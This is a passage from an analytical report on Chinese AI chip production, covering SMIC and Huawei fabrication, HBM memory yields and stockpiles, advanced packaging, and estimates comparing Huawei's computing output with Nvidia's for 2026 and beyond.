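SMIC's financial results mostly reflect its whole business, so they are of little use for judging its advanced production. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that Zhao credited faster demand for AI-related products, such as controllers, specialty memory and a type of chip common in power supplies. Data centres need these parts too,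 but adding production lines for them doesn't increase the supply of accelerator dies.

A factory that makes mature chips can be converted to make advanced ones. The same immersion DUV machine can print 28-nanometre chips in one exposure or 7-nanometre chips in several. The conversion also requires more precise equipment for other steps and engineers who know the process. According to Huxiu, SMIC has licensed its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. That could spread the knowledge beyond SMIC's factories.

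### Huawei's own factories

Huawei is also building a network of chip factories. According to Patel and colleagues, it bought almost no chip-making equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some of these machines are for production, and some are for Huawei's engineers to take apart and copy. The toolmaker SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion.

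It is much less clear how many chips these factories make. In September 2025 SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips that came from Chinese factories. In February 2026 two companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, were building pilot lines and development capacity, some of it for processes finer than 10 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware. By May Huawei was adding two dedicated plants that could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines, though Tom's Hardware notes that it is unclear who owns the plants.

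Owning factories would give Huawei more control and leave more of SMIC's wafers for Cambricon and other designers. But Huawei would have to master the same difficult process, and its factories may compete with SMIC for scarce machines and engineers. China's total chip output therefore depends less on who owns the new plants than on whether they bring in tools that SMIC couldn't have used.

### Dies from TSMC

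Many of the logic dies in Huawei's recent accelerators came from Taiwan. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. Each 910C accelerator needs two dies, so that was enough for about 1.45 million accelerators before any losses in packaging.

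At the yields in the earlier table, SMIC would have needed about 200,000 wafers to make that many dies, or 17,000 a month for a year. That is nearly all the advanced output Nikkei reported for China in early 2026. The stockpile therefore gave SMIC at least a year to improve its process while Huawei kept selling accelerators. It also makes Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 a poor guide to what Chinese factories could produce.

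Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by about June 2026. They also believe TSMC has made server processors and networking chips for Huawei through intermediaries, which would free SMIC's wafers for accelerators. Other Chinese phone companies, including Xiaomi and Oppo, can legally buy chips from TSMC, so SMIC doesn't have to supply them.

### Foreign machines

Chinese factories still make their advanced chips mainly on imported equipment. SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips depended on DUV machines it had bought from ASML before restrictions took effect, as CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

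Gaps between governments' rules made stockpiling easier. When the United States announced new controls, the Netherlands and Japan often followed about six months later, or not at all, and Chinese companies placed rush orders in the meantime, according to Patel and colleagues. ASML can also still legally sell its NXT:1980 series to some Chinese factories, and these machines can make 7-nanometre-class chips with multipatterning. China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times.

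A proposed US law, the MATCH Act, would close much of this route. Members of Congress introduced it in April 2026, and it was still a bill in August. According to Tom's Hardware, it would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. It would also ban servicing of the machines these companies already own. The sales ban would slow SMIC's expansion, and the servicing ban could also cut its existing output, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

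### Chinese machines

Chinese toolmakers are making progress in everything except lithography. Their share of the Chinese market rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, and they supply about 40% of the equipment for etching and depositing thin films, according to CSIS. Most of these machines probably go to factories that make older generations of chips. The toolmaker Naura reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production.

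Aishengna planned to make about five immersion DUV lithography machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026, according to bin.ua. The site adds that some critical parts of the Chinese machines still come from Japan and that late deliveries from local suppliers are holding back production. JP Morgan's analysts cautioned that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that can run reliably for thousands of wafers.

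A month before the news of these machines, the AI Futures Project forecast that commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV would arrive in the mid-2030s, meaning large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips with Chinese machines. The news does not contradict that forecast, because Aishengna's first machines were still in tests for 28-nanometre chips. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nevertheless presents the two as contradictory.

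The forecast uses ASML's history as a guide. One method starts from the date China began DUV work and adds the time the world industry took to get from early DUV work to 7-nanometre production in 2018. The other matches China's latest prototype to the most similar ASML machine and adds the time that later steps took. The AI Futures Project judges that China's 2025 DUV prototype resembles ASML's 2007 machines. ASML produced a machine suited to 7-nanometre chips eight years after 2007, and TSMC was using such machines commercially 11 years after 2007, which gives a range of 2033 to 2036 for China.

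| Milestone | From the start of development | From the 2025 prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese DUV machines in commercial 7 nm production | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| Chinese EUV machines in commercial 5 nm production | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These dates are based on one company's experience, and the DUV dates may be too late. Between 2007 and 2018, part of the wait was for chipmakers to develop a 7-nanometre process, which SMIC already has. Chinese engineers also know which approaches worked for ASML. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

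The best argument for a slow timetable is that a new machine improves mainly through use. ASML refined its EUV machines with TSMC's engineers. Chinese factories have preferred imported tools because every failed wafer costs them money. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory. SMIC has since tested one, and tighter controls on imports would give it more reason to keep trying.

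### Progress on EUV

China's EUV work is at a much earlier stage than its DUV work. Chinese media reported that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV in 2025 and mass production in 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware, no primary source ever confirmed those reports.

Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that Langdao Silex claims 90% of its 15-watt EUV light source is Chinese-made. According to Li, the main remaining problems are power and long-term stability. Jacobs reports that the Changchun Institute of Optics, which leads the work on Chinese mirrors, combined EUV light with a working optical system in early 2025.

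South Korean specialists are sceptical of China's announcements of EUV progress. Ahn Jin-ho, who researches EUV at Hanyang University, thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are futile. He notes that a Korean company, Esol, could also claim to have built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, though this would mean little for commercial production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years.

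The government's 2028 target for the Shenzhen prototype is to make working chips, which is well short of commercial production. ASML's machines were at a similar pre-commercial stage from 2006 until 2019. Even if China meets its target, SMIC will probably still depend on DUV multipatterning for its accelerator dies at the end of the decade.

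## High-bandwidth memory and packaging

About half of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 probably contain no HBM, because Huawei can't get enough of it. CXMT was producing only small amounts of HBM by late 2026, and about four-fifths of it was unusable. China is stronger in packaging, which Huawei hopes will make up for some of the limits of SMIC's older processes.

### Building an HBM stack

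An HBM stack begins as wafers of DRAM. The factory etches thousands of narrow holes into each wafer and fills them with copper to make vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. It glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, half the thickness of a sheet of paper. Then it cuts out the dies and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, whose circuits pass data between the stack and the accelerator.

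CXMT joins the stacked dies with the same method as SK Hynix, according to ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. A machine first tacks each die in place with heat. Heating the full stack then finishes the joints, after which a liquid resin fills the gaps and hardens.

A stack that meets the HBM3E standard has 1,024 data lines, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Together they carry up to about 1.2 terabytes (TB) per second. With current dies, an eight-layer stack holds 24 gigabytes (GB) and a twelve-layer stack 36 GB.

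One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all eight work is

0.95^8 ≈ 0.66.

Yield falls to 54% for a stack of twelve layers. Taller stacks cause yield and heat problems even for the leading makers. Tom's Hardware reports that SK Hynix told investors that making stacks shorter would let it produce more of them with the same capacity.

CXMT's yields are far lower. *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026) relays a report from the South Korean newspaper Chosun that 25–30% of the company's eight-layer HBM3 stacks work at first and about 70% of those pass the final tests, for an overall yield of 18–21%. The article adds that CXMT can make the dies well and that the main difficulty is joining them. Each HBM chip may have about 3,000 vertical connections. If all of them had to work, a 95% success rate per layer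 would allow only one failure in about 60,000 connections, though spare connections relax this somewhat.

SK Hynix's yield is around 70%, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard. If all losses were spread evenly over eight layers, a 70% yield would mean that 96% of SK Hynix's layers succeed, and a 20% yield would mean that 82% of CXMT's do. At those rates, the yield for twelve-layer stacks would be 59% at SK Hynix and 9% at CXMT.

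The Standard also puts CXMT's yield at 20–30%, but for HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. In tests, that memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, so the reports may describe more similar products than the names suggest.

### Why generating text needs fast memory

A language model answers a request in two stages, called prefill and decode. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt, and it can read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) once and apply them to many tokens, or fragments of text, together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each new token it has to read the weights again, along with stored data about the conversation so far.

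Suppose a model has 80 billion weights of one byte each and serves one user. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 1.6 × 10¹¹ in total. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT both perform about 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, but their memory speeds differ.

| Task | 950PR, 1.6 TB/s | 950DT, 4 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the weights once | 50 ms | 20 ms |
| Arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt | 320 ms | 320 ms |
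| Arithmetic for one new token | 0.16 ms | 0.16 ms |

The two chips process the prompt equally fast, because even the slower memory delivers the weights well before the arithmetic finishes. When generating text, the 950DT produces at most 50 tokens per second and the 950PR at most 20, and both spend nearly all their time waiting for memory.

Real services answer many users at once, so the chip can use each reading of the weights for several answers, but it must still read each user's conversation data separately. Fast memory also matters for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Patel and colleagues consider slower kinds of memory unsuitable for leading models trained this way.

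### The foreign stockpile

Chinese companies obtained about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the US restrictions of December 2024 took full effect. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. Each stack held 16 GB, so an Ascend 910C with 128 GB needed eight. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made roughly 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. If 20% of packages failed, making them took about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 working 910Cs.

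Smuggled HBM probably made the stockpile last longer. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used enough of it in 2025 to start 2026 with stockpiled memory for 430,000 910Cs, instead of 280,000. It expects Huawei to use up that memory during the year. Patel and colleagues had expected China to run out by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling estimate is highly speculative. It is based on unusual revenue increases at two distributors of Samsung memory, which analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China. The Standard reports that buying through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

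### CXMT's production

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats these as rates for the end of each year, so most months of 2026 would be well below 30,000. It also assumes that turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes five months, so wafers started after July add nothing to that year's output. Together, the two adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

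CXMT has plenty of ordinary DRAM wafers. Maruccia, in *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*, relays a forecast of 350,000–375,000 a month by the end of 2026, so HBM would take less than a tenth of them. (The 720,000 in the title is quarterly.) But CXMT doesn't have enough equipment and experience to turn those wafers into working HBM stacks.

CXMT also has a financial reason to move slowly. Its main business had a gross margin of almost 85% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Moving a wafer from ordinary memory to HBM means giving up very profitable sales for a product whose units mostly fail. The prospectus for CXMT's July stock-market listing includes no HBM project, although Chinese accelerator makers that can't get enough memory have put pressure on the company.

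CXMT has progressed more slowly than it planned. It aimed to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but ZDNet Korea reported that in April it was still ordering only enough materials and parts for samples. By December it had started production, with a fifth of the output usable, according to Hindustan Times. In late October it expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Asianet Newsable reports that CXMT plans to expand capacity in 2027, and that people familiar with the company put it three to five years behind the leading makers.

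A new plant in Shanghai will stack and package the dies. It is due by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month, according to Tom's Hardware. If these are wafers, the plant could handle everything SemiAnalysis expects from CXMT at that point. If they are stacks, it could supply only enough for 7,500 Ascend 950DTs a month, since each needs four.

These reports make the forecasts for 2026 look optimistic. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks. Epoch AI's median estimate is that CXMT and the smaller maker XMC will supply enough HBM for 240,000 finished 950DTs, which would contain 960,000 stacks.

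### Smaller memory makers and equipment

Since February 2024, XMC, in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month, but Tom's Hardware could find no confirmed production. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. If XMC made none, Huawei's domestic HBM supply in that model would fall by only about an eighth.

Other companies appear further from producing HBM. Fujian Jinhua makes an older kind of ordinary DRAM and sells about 90% of its output to Huawei. SwaySure, reportedly backed by Huawei, is building a DRAM line with 28-nanometre technology, which the analyst Jim Handy doubts could make HBM. YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, is testing DRAM but doesn't appear to make HBM either.

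US controls cover some of the equipment these companies need, but China has several ways around them. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List. Patel and colleagues found that CXMT could still buy advanced equipment for vertical connections from Japan. Newer bonding machines for HBM3 are restricted, but older ones can do the same work more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to stack CXMT's dies, so controls on CXMT alone would not stop them from doing that work.

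China's HBM shortage should ease considerably if production grows as forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Better yields would help as much as new production lines. Raising CXMT's yield from 20% to 60% would triple its usable output from the same number of wafers.

### Two versions of the Ascend 950

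Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around the memory shortage. The 950PR, already in mass production in early 2026, is for prefill and recommendation systems. The 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, has much faster memory for decode and other memory-dependent work. Both use the same kind of logic die, so Huawei can pair it with whichever memory is available.

Huawei calls its HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 memory "proprietary HBMs", and Tom's Hardware describes a card with the 950PR as having 112 GB of HBM. But Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones, which CXMT can make in large amounts. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950PR's total bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s also fits this view, since it is half that of the 910C and little more than a single HBM3E stack can provide.

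The 950DT comes with either 144 GB or 96 GB of memory. Epoch AI concludes that the 96 GB version probably has four eight-layer stacks instead of four twelve-layer ones, which suits CXMT's present abilities. It can't be a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack, because that would have 108 GB and a bandwidth of 3 TB/s, and Huawei lists 4 TB/s for both versions. Each of the four stacks must therefore deliver 1 TB/s, but the HBM3 standard allows only about 0.8 TB/s, so CXMT's HBM3 may be too slow.

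Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 depends on several sources of memory:

| Accelerator | Likely source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Samsung stockpile, stretched by smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese HBM therefore accounts for only 16% of the 1.5 million units. Patel and colleagues had forecast that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. The use of slower memory explains much of the difference between that forecast and the 1.5 million estimate, but it makes half of the estimated units poorly suited to generating text.

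Other accelerator makers are short of memory too. The Standard reports that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by 20–50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

Huawei's next Ascend chip, the 960DT, may still depend on foreign memory. It is due in early 2027 with up to 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, compared with 8 TB/s for Nvidia's B300. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers that much of its HBM will come from Samsung and SK Hynix. This HBM is unlikely to come from the old stockpile, whose stacks hold 16 GB each, because a 288 GB chip would need 18 of them. If the report is right, Huawei probably has or expects another supply of newer HBM, despite the US restrictions.

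Huawei is also developing its own high-bandwidth memory design, which it will present at a chip conference in February 2027. The design has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as the HBM4 standard, and joins five layers by bonding whole wafers together. This is efficient, but the factory can't choose only working dies for each stack. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work, only about a third of the stacks do (0.8^5). unwire.hk notes that Huawei has not disclosed who would make the memory, what its yield is or whether it is ready for mass production.

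### Putting more silicon in a package

Packaging can make an accelerator faster without denser transistors. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028 with four times the performance of the 950, but SMIC's next process will probably increase transistor density by only about 20%. If the remaining 3.3-fold improvement came entirely from more silicon, each accelerator would need about 2,700 mm² of logic instead of 800 mm². Better circuit design or higher clock speeds could reduce that area, but Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both.

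Larger packages are harder to make. A 910C contains two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. If each of the ten parts is equally likely to cause a failure, each has about a 98% chance of being attached correctly. At that rate, 64% of packages with twice as many parts would work, and each failure would waste twice as much silicon.

The edges of a logic die also limit how much memory it can use. The memory sits beside the die, so its connections must fit along the edges. A die with sides twice as long has four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge length for connections. Huawei proposes putting memory, power delivery and optical connections above or below the logic, where the room for connections grows with the die's area, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era*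 (2026).

Huawei can draw on a strong domestic packaging industry. Foreign chip companies have outsourced packaging to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. YMTC's flash memory already uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on two pieces of silicon directly, without solder. According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung licensed YMTC's bonding patents in February 2025. The deal is one of the better signs that some Chinese chip patents are valuable to foreign manufacturers.

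China can also buy most of the equipment for hybrid bonding. US controls don't cover the machines that align and bond wafers or place individual dies, although they cover those that fill vertical vias with metal. Epoch AI notes that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of machines that bond individual dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Those sales include all of Besi's products, so they are only a rough guide to China's purchases of hybrid bonding equipment.

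### LogicFolding in phones

LogicFolding, Huawei's technique for stacking logic, splits a processor's circuits between two dies bonded face to face, so signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across one die. Huawei first used it in the Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* describes Huawei's claim of about 50 million connections between the dies, spaced 1.5 micrometres apart. A grid with that spacing on a die of 121 mm² has room for about 54 million, so the claimed count is at least consistent with the spacing.

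By comparison, AMD's first processors with memory stacked on top had connections 9 micrometres apart. Huawei's figure would mean 36 times as many connections per unit of area, but that figure comes from the company's own paper.

A teardown found that the chip's upper die holds its main computing circuits, while the lower one holds mostly cache (a small store of fast memory) and external connections. Cache produces less heat than computing circuits and doesn't need as advanced a process. *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026) reports that SMIC probably makes the upper die with its N+3 process and the lower one with the older N+2. This design is easier to build than two stacked layers of hot computing logic, which a folded accelerator might need.

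Huawei reports a 54% increase in density, but it counts the transistors in both dies and divides by the area of one. By this measure, the new chip has about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 155 million before. This implies roughly 30% more transistors in total, but the two dies use about 70% more silicon than the old chip. Folding saves space in a phone, and the shorter wires may make the chip faster, but folding doesn't get more transistors out of each of SMIC's scarce wafers.

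Huawei's claims about power are similar. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, lists reductions of 66% for the AI processor, 58% for the graphics processor and 41% for a fast CPU core. For the CPU, Epoch AI found that Huawei compared the new core at 0.9 volts and 2.5 GHz with the old one at 1.1 volts and 2.75 GHz. Power rises roughly with the clock speed and the square of the voltage, so those settings alone would give

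1 − (0.9 ÷ 1.1)² × (2.5 ÷ 2.75) ≈ 39%.

Folding may still account for some of the saving, if shorter wires let the core do the same work at lower settings. But Huawei measured its 13% gain in maximum clock speed at the full 1.1 volts, so a core can't have both that gain and the saving at once. In the AI processor, much of the saving probably comes from the chip's larger size. The new processor has 2.5 times the area of the old one and runs at a 63% lower clock speed, which together would give about the same performance (2.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.93).

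Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, sees little that is new in the idea. Foreign interest in the patents is uncertain. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that Qualcomm would license patents behind LogicFolding, but Qualcomm denied that its deal with Huawei concerned the technology. Centrum.cz's *Qualcomm uzavřel licenční dohodu s Huawei, koupí si i její patenty* points out that the denial could also mean the deal covered more than LogicFolding.

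### Folding an accelerator

Huawei plans to release its first folded accelerator, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Before then, it will use several generations of phone chips to improve the folding process. The next Kirin, in 2027, is to have connections 1 micrometre apart, and Huawei aims for 0.72 micrometres about two years after that. Huawei sells many phones, which should give it plenty of practice at bonding chips.

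Huawei's roadmap shows density growing by about 5% a year after the first fold, from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030. Two layers at the 2025 density could hold at most 310 million, so Huawei may be planning to fold more of each chip until it nears that limit. It expects density to jump to 400 million in 2031, which may require a third layer. Epoch AI notes that the controlled equipment becomes more important then, because extra layers need more vertical vias.

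Large dies have lower yields and are also harder to bond. Huawei told engineers that LogicFolding needs connections less than 2 micrometres apart, aligned to within 0.5 micrometres, according to Silicon Semiconductor. A large die is more likely to warp, which makes this accuracy harder to achieve across its whole surface.

Heat is another obstacle. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an accelerator draws hundreds, and heat from one layer has to pass through or around the other. Designers also need software that can divide circuits between layers, and Huawei has only begun to develop it.

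Nvidia will probably stack logic sooner than Huawei and with denser transistors. Its Feynman accelerators, expected in 2028, will reportedly combine stacked dies with TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. Even if Huawei reaches its 2031 density target, its chips will still use 5- to 7-nanometre-class transistors. Epoch AI expects those chips to be worse than a true 1.4-nanometre chip in energy efficiency, yield and cost.

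## How much AI computing power Chinese factories produce

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships that year. Other Chinese designers may bring the country's total to 5% or 6% of Nvidia's. Chinese accelerators now outsell foreign ones in China, but so far they have mostly replaced Nvidia's chips without adding much to the total supply. Huawei still can't meet demand in China.

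### From chips to computing power

Epoch AI counts each Ascend 950 as 0.51 of an H100. It normally makes this conversion by comparing chips' speeds in FP8, an eight-bit number format. The older 910C has no built-in support for FP8, so it is compared at sixteen-bit speeds instead. Epoch AI's total implies that each 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

| Accelerator, 2026 | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
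|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

About 43% of this computing power depends on foreign memory. The accelerators with Chinese memory provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly from its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations, with a combined power of 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia therefore makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as powerful:

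3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26.

Nvidia's total also leaves out Google's accelerators and other American designs.

### Checking the estimate

Half of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips comes from a Tom's Hardware report that Huawei aimed to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. Epoch AI based the other half on its estimates of Huawei's HBM supply, of which the smuggled part is the most speculative. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's computing power is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

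The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips. That report may be based on the same company plan, so it adds little independent support.

First-half shipments are a better check. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China from January to June 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. Huawei could do this, because it planned full-scale shipments of the 950PR for the second half and the launch of the 950DT for the fourth quarter, but it has little room for delays.

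Huawei's revenue forecast suggests it may make fewer than 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Based on orders it had already received, the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That would average $8,000 per chip across 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT, so 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving only about $4,700 for each of the other chips. Alternatively, Huawei may have received more orders since the forecast, or it may sell some of its 2026 chips in 2027.

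DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship a total of 2.1 million high-end data-centre accelerators this year, more than half of them from Huawei. This is consistent with Huawei shipping anywhere from just over a million Ascend chips to Epoch AI's figure.

### Earlier estimates

Outside analysts underestimated Huawei's production in 2025. That June, the US Commerce Department put China's output at 200,000 AI chips. In December, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, assumed 400,000 for Huawei in its middle case. Its deliberately aggressive case doubled this to 800,000, which was close to later figures of 812,000 for Huawei's 2025 shipments.

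| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | Under 4% in 2026 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM | – | – |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |

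Doubling the number of Huawei chips barely changes the comparison with Nvidia, so McGuire's main conclusion holds despite his low estimate for 2025. Huawei's share falls even in the high case, because Nvidia's chips improve faster and its production also grows.

Patel and colleagues also calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every logic die. This is the largest estimate of how much the memory shortage reduces China's output, and it depends on their high figure for SMIC's capacity. Five million 910Cs need 10 million dies, which would take about 60,000 wafers a month at 14 working dies per wafer, the yield implied by Epoch AI's defect density. Even on Patel and colleagues' figure, SMIC would have to devote its entire advanced capacity to Huawei, and Nikkei's estimate of China's output is less than a third of those 60,000 wafers. Huawei would probably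 run short of logic dies well before 5 million accelerators, even with unlimited memory.

### Other Chinese designers

Chinese companies other than Huawei sell many accelerators, though most are probably weaker than Huawei's Ascend. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* lists 2025 shipments. The 2026 figures below for the smaller companies are IDC's market shares converted into units.

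| Company | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | About 60,000 |
| All companies | 4.0 million | 2.0 million |

Cambricon is unlikely to meet its 2026 target. It planned to deliver about 500,000 accelerators, including up to 300,000 of its best, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Based on the IDC figures, it would have to deliver about 400,000 of them in the second half of the year. It depends on SMIC, where only about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies work, and it competes with Huawei for wafers and HBM.

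Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power that Chinese designers produce, which would put the national total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That share may be too high. Huawei shipped only about 44% of Chinese accelerators in the first half of 2026, so for the 80% share to be right, the other chips would have to average a fifth of the power of Huawei's Ascend chips. If they averaged half, China's total would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of Nvidia's.

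### Output with Chinese HBM alone

Huawei's supply of foreign memory will run out, so Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power the company could produce using only HBM from CXMT and XMC. The estimate is about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output, and about a million in 2028, or 1%. It excludes the 950PR, which doesn't appear to use HBM.

Epoch AI splits this gap into two parts. The first is how much more usable HBM Nvidia has, and the second is how much more computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte:

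2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99.

Chinese memory makers would close most of the gap in HBM over these two years. But Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would more than triple, so the overall gap would only halve.

Some of that growing advantage comes from Nvidia's plans to use less memory. Nvidia originally planned about 1,000 GB for its Rubin Ultra accelerator but is now considering versions with as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce everywhere. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. If Nvidia returned to the original design, its advantage per gigabyte would fall to roughly 2.3, and the overall gap to about 25. Huawei could also put less memory beside each logic die, but it would then need more dies from SMIC.

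More smuggling would increase Huawei's output but still leave it far below Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI also made a rougher estimate for 2030, using generous assumptions about Chinese memory production. It found that Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

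### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its next accelerator, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and announced the 980 for 2029, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The table draws mainly on Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Speeds are in units of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Four-bit arithmetic is faster but less precise than eight-bit, and developers use it mostly to run finished models.

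| Accelerator | Release | Eight-bit speed | Four-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
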